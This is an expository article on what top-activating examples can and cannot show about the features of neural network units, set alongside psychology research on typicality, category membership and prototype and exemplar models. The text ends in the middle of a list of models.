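# What top-activating examples can and cannot reveal about a learned concept

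## What are top-activating examples, and how are they used to name a unit?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers stand for. They often pick one quantity inside the network, search a large collection of texts or images for the inputs that give it the highest values, and look at what those inputs have in common. If the twenty highest-scoring passages all mention bridges, the researcher labels the quantity "bridges".

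A unit's *top-activating examples* are the inputs, among those searched, that give it its highest values. Much of what people believe about how language and vision models work internally comes from studying these examples. They may not give a fair picture of the unit, though, because it can take a non-zero value on thousands of inputs, at any strength from barely above zero up to its maximum, and the list holds only a handful from the top of that range.

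### Neurons, directions and features

A *unit* is any single quantity inside a network that someone tries to interpret. Its *activation* is its value on a given input. In a language model, that input is usually one token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it.

The most familiar unit is the *neuron*. It multiplies each number from the layer before it by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation.

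A *direction* is more general than a neuron. At any point in the computation, the numbers in a layer form a long list, x, which gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is another list of the same length, w. Its activation, w·x, is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and it measures how far x lies along w. A single neuron is the special case where w has only one non-zero entry.

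A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few active features from a large set. Each *SAE feature* has its own direction w and its own constant b, and its activation is

f(x) = ReLU(w·x + b)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With b = −3, say, a state for which w·x is 5 gives an activation of 2, and a state for which w·x is 2 gives zero. Training penalises both the error in the rewritten state and the total amount of activation, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average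 token.

Researchers use SAEs because neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one with its own combination of neurons. Researchers use an SAE to try to find those combinations. Bricken and colleagues found features that were much easier to interpret than the neurons, though they did not think the features were completely free of polysemanticity.

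### From a sorted list to a name

The procedure starts with a collection of inputs and can only find examples that the collection contains. Templeton and colleagues used two public text collections, the Pile and Common Crawl. They warn that these contain none of the human–assistant dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tuned the model, so a feature specific to such dialogues may not show up clearly. Some features may not activate on a collection at all. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran a model with a 131,000-feature SAE over 10 million tokens, in 256-token pieces. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated, which left no examples to sort for those features.

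Next, the researcher runs the network over the whole collection and records the unit's activation on every input. A text yields one number per token, and an image yields one per location or patch. For images, *DUNE* (2026) ranks the locations themselves, while *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) combines the numbers into one score per image and ranks the images. The researcher then sorts the entries from highest to lowest and keeps the first k, often 10 or 20. For text, the researcher also keeps some of the surrounding words, because a token such as "the" is uninformative on its own.

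The last step is to read the examples and name the unit. One feature in the smallest of the Claude SAEs has top examples about a bridge that every train line has to cross, an underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, traffic on the approaches to bridges and tunnels, a plan to continue across an aqueduct towards Wrexham, and the Transbay Tube. Templeton and colleagues call it "transit infrastructure". Such a label is a *description*, a short statement by a person or a language model of what a unit responds to.

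The label is sensible, but a reader with only these five passages might as easily have written "transport bottlenecks". Two of them call the crossing a choke point, and a third is about crowds trying to leave a city. To choose between the two labels, one would want to know whether the feature activates on a quiet country bridge or on a bottleneck in a factory, and a list of the highest activations may include neither. Templeton and colleagues also looked beyond the five passages, and report strong activations on ferries and even wormholes.

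*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls this approach "bottom-up" because researchers start with a feature and infer its meaning from the inputs that strongly activate it. In the "top-down" alternative, they start with a predefined concept and look for features associated with it. This search is more targeted, but it can only find concepts that someone thought to look for.

### Descriptions written by language models

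The language model GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to read a list of top-activating examples for each one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), GPT-4 receives top-activating passages in which each token is paired with the neuron's activation, rescaled from 0 to 10, and writes a short description of the neuron.

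The next step is to score the description. A language model uses it to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token of some other text, without access to the true activations. Researchers call this step simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. OpenAI's summary of the work, under the same title, reports that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, got descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly.

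Top-activating examples also affect how descriptions are scored. Bricken and colleagues point out that Bills and colleagues tested their descriptions on a mixture of top examples and random text. An SAE feature is at zero on nearly all random text, so a description can score well on such a test by separating the feature's strongest activations from zero, and intermediate activations hardly affect the score.

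Newer versions are cheap. Paulo and colleagues show a model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, and put the cost at $200 per million features. They also replaced simulation with easier questions. In "detection", a second model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

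Many of these pipelines no longer show the describing model only the highest-activating examples. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten top examples and adds five from each quarter of the non-zero activations, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling from across the whole range as typical. A smaller change, which *Circuit Insights* uses for comparison, is to draw 15 inputs at random from the 1,000 with the highest activations. "Top-activating examples" can therefore mean anything from the ten highest to a sample from a much larger group of high activations, so it helps to check which one a given description is based on.

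It is also better not to rely on a single score. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features several times, changing only which activating examples they drew from the collection. Under both simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The average scores looked stable throughout, so a researcher who checked only the averages would have missed this. The study covered only two models, with one layer in each.

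### Why the top of the list became the default

Researchers probably rely on top-activating examples mainly because they are easy and inexpensive to use. Once the activations are saved, sorting them takes almost no effort, and a person can read twenty passages quickly. A plain random sample of text would be useless for most SAE features, because nearly every passage would have an activation of zero. Asking people to judge a description against more than the top examples is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimated that a large study of five methods for describing vision neurons would cost $108,000. New methods for sampling and for pooling the raters' answers reduced that to $720.

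The examples are also real inputs that nobody created to fit a hypothesis. Each one shows the unit activating on the kind of input the network might actually receive.

Patterns are also easy to see in top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well passages fitted the descriptions of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the passages with strong activations all fitted very well. They had picked these four because they were straightforward to interpret, so this is a best case. They treat the top inputs as "the most extreme examples of the feature", and add that the largest activations have the most impact on what the model does. If that is right, someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour has good reason to explain the strongest activations correctly first.

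*Circuit Insights* also notes earlier work suggesting that using more than 5 to 10 top examples brings little improvement. Ten examples may be enough to identify what a unit responds to, or the next ones may just be too similar to the first ten to add information, which would be a weaker reason to stop there.

### Writing inputs instead of finding them

A researcher can also construct an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible, rather than search a dataset for one. This is called *activation maximisation*, and one way to do it is to start from an image and adjust it step by step to raise the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) argues for this method on the grounds that a dataset may not contain what a neuron responds to most, and that a set of high-activation images may not add up to a coherent summary.

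Text is harder to adjust in small steps because there is no token halfway between two others. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write passages for any direction it receives. The training rewarded passages on which the original model's internal state lined up closely with that direction. They tested the method on 512 SAE features, generating eight passages for each. For 89% of the features, at least one of the eight passages activated the feature. For about 30%, the best passage activated it more strongly than anything found in a search of 10 million tokens, so for many features the top examples from a corpus don't show how strongly the feature can activate.

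However, examples with higher activations did not produce better descriptions. Descriptions that a language model wrote from the generated passages fitted only 38% of the held-out passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions written from ordinary corpus text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to the generated passages being so similar to one another. That is plausible, but choosing the passages for variety instead of activation strength did not close the gap, so the cause is still uncertain.

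### Good examples and members

A list of top-activating examples contains only a small fraction of a feature's activations. In an SAE with about a million features, of which 300 are active on each token, an average feature is active on roughly three tokens in ten thousand, or about 3,000 times over 10 million tokens. A list of 20 examples holds less than 1% of those activations, and they are the strongest ones rather than a random sample.

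Everyday categories show why that might matter. A penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, though most people would call the robin a better example. A bat has wings and flies but is not a bird. *Typicality* is how good an example something is of its category, and *category membership* is whether it belongs to the category. Suppose someone who has never met the word "bird" is given twenty pictures of the best examples, all robins, sparrows and finches, and has to say what the word means. They could answer "small animal that flies", which fits every picture but wrongly excludes penguins and includes bats. Nothing in the pictures would reveal either mistake.

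A description of a unit can fail in two ways. It can leave out inputs that activate the unit, which is a failure of coverage, or include inputs on which the unit stays at zero, which is a failure of sensitivity. Bricken and colleagues found the first kind of failure in neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to one thing when judged by their top examples, but respond to several when weaker activations are also examined.

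It is harder to say how far the comparison with birds holds. A zoologist can determine whether a penguin is a bird without considering how birdlike it looks. For a unit, researchers usually have only the activation, and they have to decide whether a value of 0.3, on a unit whose maximum is 10, marks a poor example of the concept or something outside it.

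## What do typical members tell people about where a category ends?

Semantic dementia is a disease that gradually destroys a person's knowledge of words and objects. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, review experiments in which patients with the disease excluded penguins from the category of birds and included butterflies. When patients drew animals from memory, they left the hump off a camel and gave a duck four legs. Their knowledge of typical members outlasts the rest, so they make the same mistakes about penguins and butterflies as a learner who has only seen pictures of robins and sparrows.

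Healthy adults do much better, so they must know something about birds besides what the best examples look like. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about what else they know, and about whether people make one judgement or two when they decide how good an example something is and whether it belongs to the category at all. The answer matters to anyone who names a unit from its top-activating examples.

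### What a typicality rating measures

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch doubted that everyday categories have a short list of defining features and that everything with those features belongs equally. That older view was common in philosophy, linguistics, anthropology and psychology. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she had people rate how well each of 50 to 60 items fitted their idea or image of a category name, which they could do reliably. When people were given the category name beforehand, they decided faster that two words belonged to the same category if both words named members rated as typical.

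Average typicality ratings are very stable, but individuals differ more than the averages suggest. Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1987 that two people's ratings correlate at only 0.3 to 0.6, while the same person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.8.

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) studied what makes a member of a category typical. They took 20 items from each of six categories, ranging from the best examples to the worst, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Two judges then deleted attributes that were plainly false and credited items with attributes the students had overlooked. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. If twelve of the vehicles have wheels, "has wheels" adds 12 to the score of each.

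This score ranked the items in nearly the same order as the typicality ratings. Rosch and Mervis also counted the attributes that the five most typical items in each category had in common, and did the same for the five least typical.

| Category | Rank correlation of typicality with the attribute score | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
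|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

The five most typical vehicles were car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train, and they shared 36 attributes. In four of the six categories, all 20 items shared only one attribute, and in the other two they shared none. That one attribute was often also true of many things outside the category, as "you eat it" is for fruit.

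People who heard about these results tended to insist that the members of a category have many features in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis call this an illusion. In their account, people think of the best examples when they hear the category name, and those examples do have a lot in common. Someone who saw only the five best vehicles would have 36 candidate features for what makes something a vehicle, and at most one of them would hold for all twenty vehicles.

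Poor examples of a category also tend to belong partly to another one. In a further experiment, students listed categories for each item. The less typical an item was, the less the category under study dominated the others listed, with correlations between typicality and dominance of 0.67 to 0.83. A list of a category's best members therefore leaves out most of the items that would show how it differs from neighbouring categories.

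These results are weaker evidence about membership than they seem. The twenty pieces of "furniture" included a vase and a telephone, and the twenty "weapons" included words and a screwdriver. Many people would say that these don't belong at all, and without them the remaining items might well have had more in common. The ratings didn't separate membership from typicality either. In Rosch and Mervis's printed instructions for rating pictures, the bottom of the scale covers both a very poor example and something that "is not a member at all".

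### Where people disagree

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students directly whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then had them repeat the task in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and gave the same answers both times. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions.

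Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of these items. People said yes to about 120 of them at least 95% of the time, and to 38 less than 5% of the time. The other 324, roughly two-thirds, were disputed, with rates in between. That share depends on which items McCloskey and Glucksberg chose, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the things people come across are borderline cases.

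People's changes of mind are more informative than their disagreements with one another. If each student had a precise rule for "furniture" and only the rules differed, the students would disagree with one another, but each would give the same answer twice. People's meanings do differ. Piantadosi, Kidd and colleagues estimate from similarity ratings and judgements about features that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning, and that people are unaware of the variation. But McCloskey and Glucksberg found that individuals mostly changed their answers on the same items that divided the group, so some of the uncertainty must lie within each person's concept. Vague questions don't seem to be the cause. Hampton reports that giving people a detailed scenario for each borderline case, in a later experiment with Danièle Dubois, reduced neither the disagreement nor the inconsistency.

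McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. This is a version of *graded membership*, the view that something can belong to a category to a degree. The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the data, because people can also give inconsistent answers about a category with a sharp boundary. Every whole number is either prime or not, but someone who has to judge a five-digit number at a glance may call it prime one day and not the next.

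### Graded ratings for odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tried Rosch's methods on categories with sharp boundaries (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure) and on sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable. The results were similar for both sets of categories. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and were quicker to confirm that the better ones belonged. In a third experiment, they first asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. The participants judged odd number and the other sharply bounded categories to be well defined, but still gave their members graded ratings.

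So graded ratings and response times cannot show that membership is graded, because they also appear for categories where it isn't. Membership in fruit or furniture could still be graded, since a category with fuzzy edges would produce the same kind of ratings. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept is separate from the procedures people use to identify its members. White hair and a fondness for baking may help someone spot a grandmother, but a woman is a grandmother because she is the mother of a parent.

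In *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, Kalish (1992) asked 19 students for both judgements. He first explained the difference, and the students then rated how typical each of 32 items was of its category and, separately, how far it belonged. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with an extra box at each end for "not at all" and "completely" so that students could give an absolute answer. The students evidently treated the two questions differently, since 80% of membership answers for the category "female" were absolute, compared with 46% of typicality answers.

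People gave graded answers about membership more often for animal categories, and for artefacts such as vehicles and clothing, than for "female". They did so 40% of the time even for the penguin, and under 10% of the time for the hummingbird.

Kalish cautions that typicality may have influenced the membership answers, because the typicality ratings followed a similar pattern across the categories. About a fifth of the membership answers for "female" weren't absolute either, which gives some idea of how much grading the method itself produces.

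A second study used disagreements instead of ratings. Twenty students read about two people who disagreed over whether some strange animal or object belonged to a category, and judged whether one of them had to be wrong. Very few thought both could be right when the category was something like "even number", but the figure was 20% for "dog" and 42% for "lizard". In pilot work, many students who allowed such disagreements reasoned that the two people might be using different criteria, with one perhaps going by an animal's biology and the other by its appearance. If so, membership could be all or none under each criterion, and look graded only because nobody has settled which criterion applies.

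### The quarter and the pizza

In 1989 Lance Rips looked for cases in which typicality and membership conflict. His best-known experiment concerns a round object whose diameter is halfway between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza that a person can think of. Pizzas vary much more in size than quarters do. Hampton reports that, across all the pairs of this kind that Rips used, people put the object in the more variable category, such as pizza, 63% of the time. When a separate group was asked which category the object was more similar to, 69% chose the fixed one, such as quarter. A third group, who judged typicality, split almost evenly, with 54% choosing the fixed category.

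This shouldn't happen if membership depended on similarity alone and worked the same way for every category. People seem to consider how much variation a category allows as well as how similar something is to its typical members.

Rips and Allan Collins found another difference between judgments of typicality and judgments of membership in 1993. They used groups with two common values, such as the heights of ten-year-olds and their fathers, in which hardly anyone is of average height. People rated someone of average height as more typical of the group than someone as tall as a typical child or a typical father, but less likely to belong to it.

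There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these experiments. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the quarter-and-pizza study in 1994 and found the split only when people thought aloud while classifying. Hampton also points out that participants had to guess what something was from very little information, which isn't the same as deciding whether a familiar thing belongs to a category. In his own earlier work, he told people about an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra, whereas nearly all should have if people classified animals by a strict rule about parentage.

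### One scale with a threshold

Hampton's own account derives both judgements from a single scale. He sets it out most fully in a later paper, *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (2007). A person first estimates how similar an item is to the concept. For the argument, it makes little difference whether that means similarity to a prototype, which is a summary of the category, or to remembered instances. The typicality rating rises steadily with similarity. The probability that the person calls the item a member also depends only on similarity, but it stays near zero for dissimilar items, climbs around a threshold and levels off near one. In the simplest version,

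T = s

M = Φ((s − θ)/σ)

where T is typicality, M is the probability of a yes, s is similarity and θ is the threshold. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and σ sets how gradual the climb is. An item exactly at the threshold gets a yes half the time.

Suppose a robin's similarity to the concept "bird" is 9, a penguin's is 7 and a bat's is 4, with a threshold of 5 and σ = 1. The model then gives the robin a probability above 0.999 of being accepted as a bird, the penguin 0.98 and the bat 0.16. The penguin is a worse example than the robin, but people accept it as a bird almost as often. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith had argued that typicality and membership must reflect different psychological processes, because robins and penguins differ in typicality but not in membership. Hampton points out that this difference also appears when both depend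 on similarity and the probability of membership has levelled off.

The model can also explain the pizza. If the threshold for quarters is high and the threshold for pizzas is low, an object can be more similar to a quarter and still qualify only as a pizza. Another of Rips's experiments is harder for the model to explain. In it, a birdlike creature came to look like an insect after contact with hazardous chemicals, and people judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the same change was part of the creature's normal development, people judged the young form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. A shift in the threshold can't explain why the cause of the change matters. Hampton criticizes the design on several points, but he accepts that cases like this may break the usual link between typicality and membership.

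For ordinary categories, the link is close. McCloskey and Glucksberg's data allow a fair test, because the typicality ratings and the membership answers came from different people. In Hampton's 1998 reanalysis, the two correlated at 0.89 across the 482 items. He then corrected for the fact that some lists contained more members than others, and fitted the S-shaped curve:

M = Φ(0.57 × typicality − 2.91)

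The predictions accounted for about 86% of the variance in how often people said yes. Some of that success comes from answers that are easy to predict without a theory, such as that people will say a car isn't an animal. On the 324 disputed items, the predicted and actual proportions still correlated at 0.85, which accounts for about 72% of the variance.

The fitted curve also shows that when typicality is already high, a further increase changes predicted membership little. On the ten-point scale, moving from a typicality of 5 to 6 raises the predicted share of yes answers from 48% to 69%, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 95% to 99%.

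### Where typicality mispredicts membership

Typicality matched membership much more closely for some categories than for others. Among the disputed items, the correlation between the two was 0.98 for birds but only 0.68 for fish. Items with a typicality between 5 and 6 as fish got anywhere from 20% to 90% yes answers, so items that were about equally typical could differ widely in how many people considered them fish.

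Hampton found 36 items that lay far from the curve. Whales, porpoises and seals were more typical of fish than their membership answers would suggest, and tomatoes and olives were less typical of fruit. Some items got high ratings by association, such as fever, which is a symptom of disease, and orange juice, which is a product of fruit. Neither is quite the right kind of thing to be a member. Unfamiliar items such as the lamprey seem to have had low typicality ratings simply because people didn't know them. People counted sewing machines and refrigerators as furniture less often than expected, perhaps because they thought of them as appliances.

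To test these explanations, Hampton asked 20 more students questions about every item, such as whether it was unfamiliar or only "technically speaking" a member. Most of the explanations held up, but the one about competing categories like "appliance" worked only for artefacts. Adding the successful measures raised the explained variance on the disputed items to 81%, though some systematic variation remained.

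The whale and the tomato matter most for the relation between typicality and membership. People seem to give more weight to appearance when they rate how typical an animal or plant is, and more weight to its underlying nature when they decide whether it belongs to the category. This could mean that a rule decides membership. Hampton prefers the view that people compute similarity for both judgements but weight the attributes differently. Rips had objected that a theory with freely adjustable weights can fit almost any result, and the objection has some force. On either reading, though, the two judgements rest on somewhat different attributes.

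People also don't seem to share a clear rule for cases that typicality doesn't settle. Hampton's students disagreed about tadpoles, sharks, lampreys, stingrays and seahorses, which some marked as technically fish and others as technically not fish. This suggests that the everyday concept itself is somewhat fuzzy, however a biologist would classify the animals.

### When the best example is an extreme

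A typical vehicle or bird resembles many other members of its category. But in 1985 Barsalou showed that in categories people put together for a purpose, which he called goal-derived, the best examples lie near an ideal rather than the average. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is no calories, so celery is a better example than a dish with the category's average number of calories. Hampton notes in his 2007 paper that Barsalou found some influence of ideals even in categories such as vehicle and weapon, where items that do their job well count as better examples.

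Dieciuc and Folstein use this difference to explain why some studies find typicality stable and others find that it changes with context. Typicality based on shared features is fairly stable, because the features of birds and trees don't change much from day to day, but typicality based on a goal changes with the goal. For example, a tree and a car have little in common unless someone needs a heavy object to tie a rope to.

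Hampton uses high notes on a piano to show how ideals fit the threshold model. Bass notes are clearly not high. Around the middle of the keyboard, people become more and more likely to call a note high, and above some point everyone does. Hampton supposes that typicality keeps rising with pitch all the way to the last key. Someone who heard only the top five notes would learn which direction counts as high, but not where high notes begin, and would get a strange idea of the notes people ordinarily call high. When a category involves an ideal, a list of its best examples can therefore also mislead people about its ordinary members, which may be quite unlike those examples.

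### What good examples leave open

You can't tell from the best examples of a category where the threshold for membership is or which property decides membership. In the bird example, if the threshold drops from 5 to 3, the probability that someone calls a robin a bird stays above 0.999, and the penguin's probability rises from 0.98 to almost 1. The bat's rises from 0.16 to 0.84, so most people would now call a bat a bird. A list of robins does show that the threshold isn't far above them, but any lower threshold fits the list just as well.

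Finding the deciding property is a separate problem from finding the threshold. Good examples of fish have gills, fins and a streamlined body, and they live in water. A rule based on gills would include all of them, and so would a rule based on shape and habitat, but only the second would include whales, which have no gills. Adding more trout and salmon wouldn't help to choose between the rules, because good examples tend to have all of these attributes together. To find out which rule people follow, one has to ask them about an animal that has only some of the attributes.

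## Does it matter whether a category is stored as a summary or as instances?

Someone who learned about birds from robins and sparrows might store only a prototype of birds, or they might store the individual robins and sparrows, which psychologists call *exemplars*. When they meet a penguin, they check how similar it is to whichever they stored.

People would find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin whether they stored the category as a summary or as instances, so typicality effects can't settle which one they use. But the two kinds of storage can give a category different boundaries even when its best member is the same. That affects how much a learner can work out from good examples alone.

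### Two formulas and a worked example

Both kinds of model represent items as points in a space where similar items lie close together. They convert the distance d between two points into a similarity, exp(−c·d), which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant c, called sensitivity, sets how quickly similarity falls.

A prototype model scores an item x by its similarity to one central point P_A, usually the average of the category's instances:

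S_A(x) = exp(−c·d(x, P_A))

An exemplar model adds up the item's similarities to all the remembered instances a₁, a₂, and so on:

S_A(x) = Σ exp(−c·d(x, aᵢ))

With two categories, A and B, either model can turn its scores into a probability of choosing A:

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

The exemplar formula grew out of the context model, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) for items with features such as colour and shape. In the context model, each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.2, one mismatch gives a similarity of 0.2 and two give 0.04. This is the same rule as exp(−c·d), because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. It allows a single important difference to outweigh many resemblances, as when people don't count a mannequin as a person even though it looks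 like one in most ways.

Robert Nosofsky extended the model in the 1980s to features that vary continuously and called it the *generalized context model*. It weights each dimension by how much attention people pay to it. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), he also explored using the summed similarity, S_A, as a measure of typicality.

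The models differ in an example where c = 1 and all the items lie on a line. Category A has instances at 2, 4 and 6, and category B has three instances, all at 8. The prototypes are the averages, 4 and 8.

The prototype model makes 4 the best member of A because it is the average. The exemplar model agrees: summed similarity to A's instances is 1.27 at 4 and only 1.15 at 2 or 6. Now consider an item at 6. It is two steps from each prototype, so the prototype model gives

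P(A) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻²) = 0.50

The exemplar model compares the item with the instances instead, and one of A's instances is exactly at 6:

S_A = e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + 1 = 1.154

S_B = 3e⁻² = 0.406

P(A) = 1.154 / 1.560 = 0.74

The two categories are equally likely at 6 in the prototype model and at about 6.5 in the exemplar model. Someone who knew only that 4 is the best member of A couldn't tell which boundary is right, or whether to call an item at 6.3 an A or a B.

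### An item near the prototype that is hard to learn

Before 1978, the main evidence for prototypes came from experiments in which people learned to sort patterns and then saw the average pattern for the first time. They classified it about as well as the patterns they had studied, and forgot it more slowly over the following days. Medin and Schaffer pointed out that an exemplar model can predict both results, since the average pattern usually has more close neighbours in its own category than any other pattern does. Experimenters therefore have to test other items to distinguish prototype models from exemplar models.

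In one of Medin and Schaffer's experiments, 32 people learned to sort nine cards showing geometric shapes. The cards varied in colour, form, size and number, each with two possible values, so four binary digits can describe a card.

| Category | Cards |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

In each position, most A cards have a 1, so the prototype of A is 1111, a card that nobody saw during training. Card 1110 differs from the prototype in one feature, and card 1010 differs in two. A prototype model therefore predicts that 1110 is at least as easy to learn as 1010, however much attention people pay to each feature.

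The exemplar model predicts the opposite because 1010 is one feature away from two other A cards and no B cards, whereas 1110 is one feature away from one A card and two B cards. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the model gives 1010 a 0.92 probability of being called an A and 1110 a 0.76 probability.

People made an average of 3.3 errors on 1010 while learning, and 4.9 on 1110. In a version with simple drawings of faces, the averages were 4.2 and 5.5. The difference in the face version was reliable only among the 14 of 32 people who mastered the task, but all 14 were also faster to classify 1010, the card further from the prototype.

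The advantage for exemplar models was less clear after training. When people later classified both old and new cards, the difference between 1010 and 1110 was too small to be reliable, and the best-fitting versions of the two kinds of model predicted the order of the results about equally well. People put the unseen card 1111 in category A 94% of the time, and none of them recognised it as new. Both kinds of model predict good performance on that card, so a test using only the best member of the category would not have shown where they disagree.

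People relied on neighbours even when they could see every example, so forgetting doesn't explain it. At the end of an earlier experiment with six training cards, Medin and Schaffer laid all six out in two groups and asked where some new cards belonged. People still favoured the new cards that closely resembled two cards in one group over cards that were just as close to the average but resembled one card in each group, so they weren't just comparing new cards with an average.

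### Prototypes early, exemplars late

Nine cards are few enough to memorise, especially over sixteen rounds of practice. Smith and Minda (1998) argued in *Prototypes in the Mist* that such experiments had made exemplar models look more general than they are, because the experiments used small, heavily overlapping categories and tested people after long training.

Smith and Minda ran four experiments with 32 students in each. In the first two, students learned to sort 14 six-letter nonsense words into two groups of seven. Each group had a prototype, such as "gafuzi" or "wysero", and most of the other words shared four or five letters with it. For half the students, each group also had an exception, which shared five letters with the other group's prototype. Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student's answers in successive blocks of 56 trials. They measured misfit by adding up the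 squared differences between the predicted and actual proportions of correct answers, so a lower total means a better fit.

Among students in the second experiment whose groups had exceptions, the prototype model fit better over the first three of the ten blocks, with an average misfit of 0.47 compared with 0.56 for the exemplar model. Over the last three blocks, the exemplar model fit much better, at 0.30 compared with 0.65. The prototype model also fit better early on in the first experiment and in another that used drawings of insects, but not among students in the second experiment whose groups had no exceptions.

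These early leads are small and could have many causes, so Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes and gave them the same number of trials. The prototype model fitted the simulated learners better by 0.07, close to its average early lead of 0.065 among the real students in the first experiment. The real lead was therefore about as large as we would expect if the students had used only prototypes at that stage.

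For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong group about as consistently as they put ordinary words in the right one, even though they heard a buzzer after every mistake. An exemplar model has difficulty reproducing these errors because each exception perfectly matches its own stored copy. When Smith and Minda set the model to match the students' accuracy on the prototypes, it overestimated their accuracy on the exceptions by an average of 44 percentage points.

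When each group had four words and the groups overlapped much more, the prototype model never had an advantage. By the end, its misfit was 0.73 on groups with exceptions, compared with 0.13 for the exemplar model. Which kind of memory people use thus depends on how many instances there are, how distinct the categories are and how long people have been learning.

Defenders of exemplar models have replied that the contest was unfair. The version that Smith and Minda used turns scores into choices in a fixed way, and people may answer more decisively than that. Raising both scores to a power γ before comparing them allows for this:

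P(A) = S_A^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ)

In the worked example, γ = 2 raises the exemplar model's probability at 6 from 0.74 to 0.89. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki argued in 2002 that an exemplar model with this extra parameter can account for the early results too. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute. The models also still place the boundary differently, because γ makes the change from A to B steeper without moving the point where A and B are equally likely.

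Smith and Minda proposed a mixed model. It assumes that people sometimes guess, sometimes compare an item with the prototype and sometimes recognise an item they have memorised, and it estimates how often they do each. For the large groups with exceptions, guessing faded quickly, prototype use dominated until about trial 400, and memorisation then took over. The model only requires learners to recognise old items, without summing over every instance. But recognition alone can't help them classify an item they have never seen.

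### Everyday categories and the caricature

Researchers know all the instances in a laboratory category, but they cannot list every bird or vehicle a person has encountered. So when they test everyday categories, they treat familiar kinds, such as robins and penguins, as the stored instances.

In a study of 12 such categories, Wouter Voorspoels, Wolf Vanpaemel and Gert Storms found that an exemplar model predicted people's typicality ratings better than a prototype model did. This was true of both average and individual ratings. But they had assumed that the prototype is the average member, an assumption they dropped in a 2008 follow-up, *Modeling Typicality*.

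The follow-up covered five categories of animals and six of artefacts, with between 20 and 33 members each. The researchers placed 129 animals in one space and 166 artefacts in another, according to which features people said applied to them. They then tried to predict how good an example each item was, as rated by 28 people on a 20-point scale. They compared three models:

- an exemplar model that added up an item's similarity to all members of the category
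- a prototype model that used the average member
- a "flying" prototype model that could put its central point anywhere in the space

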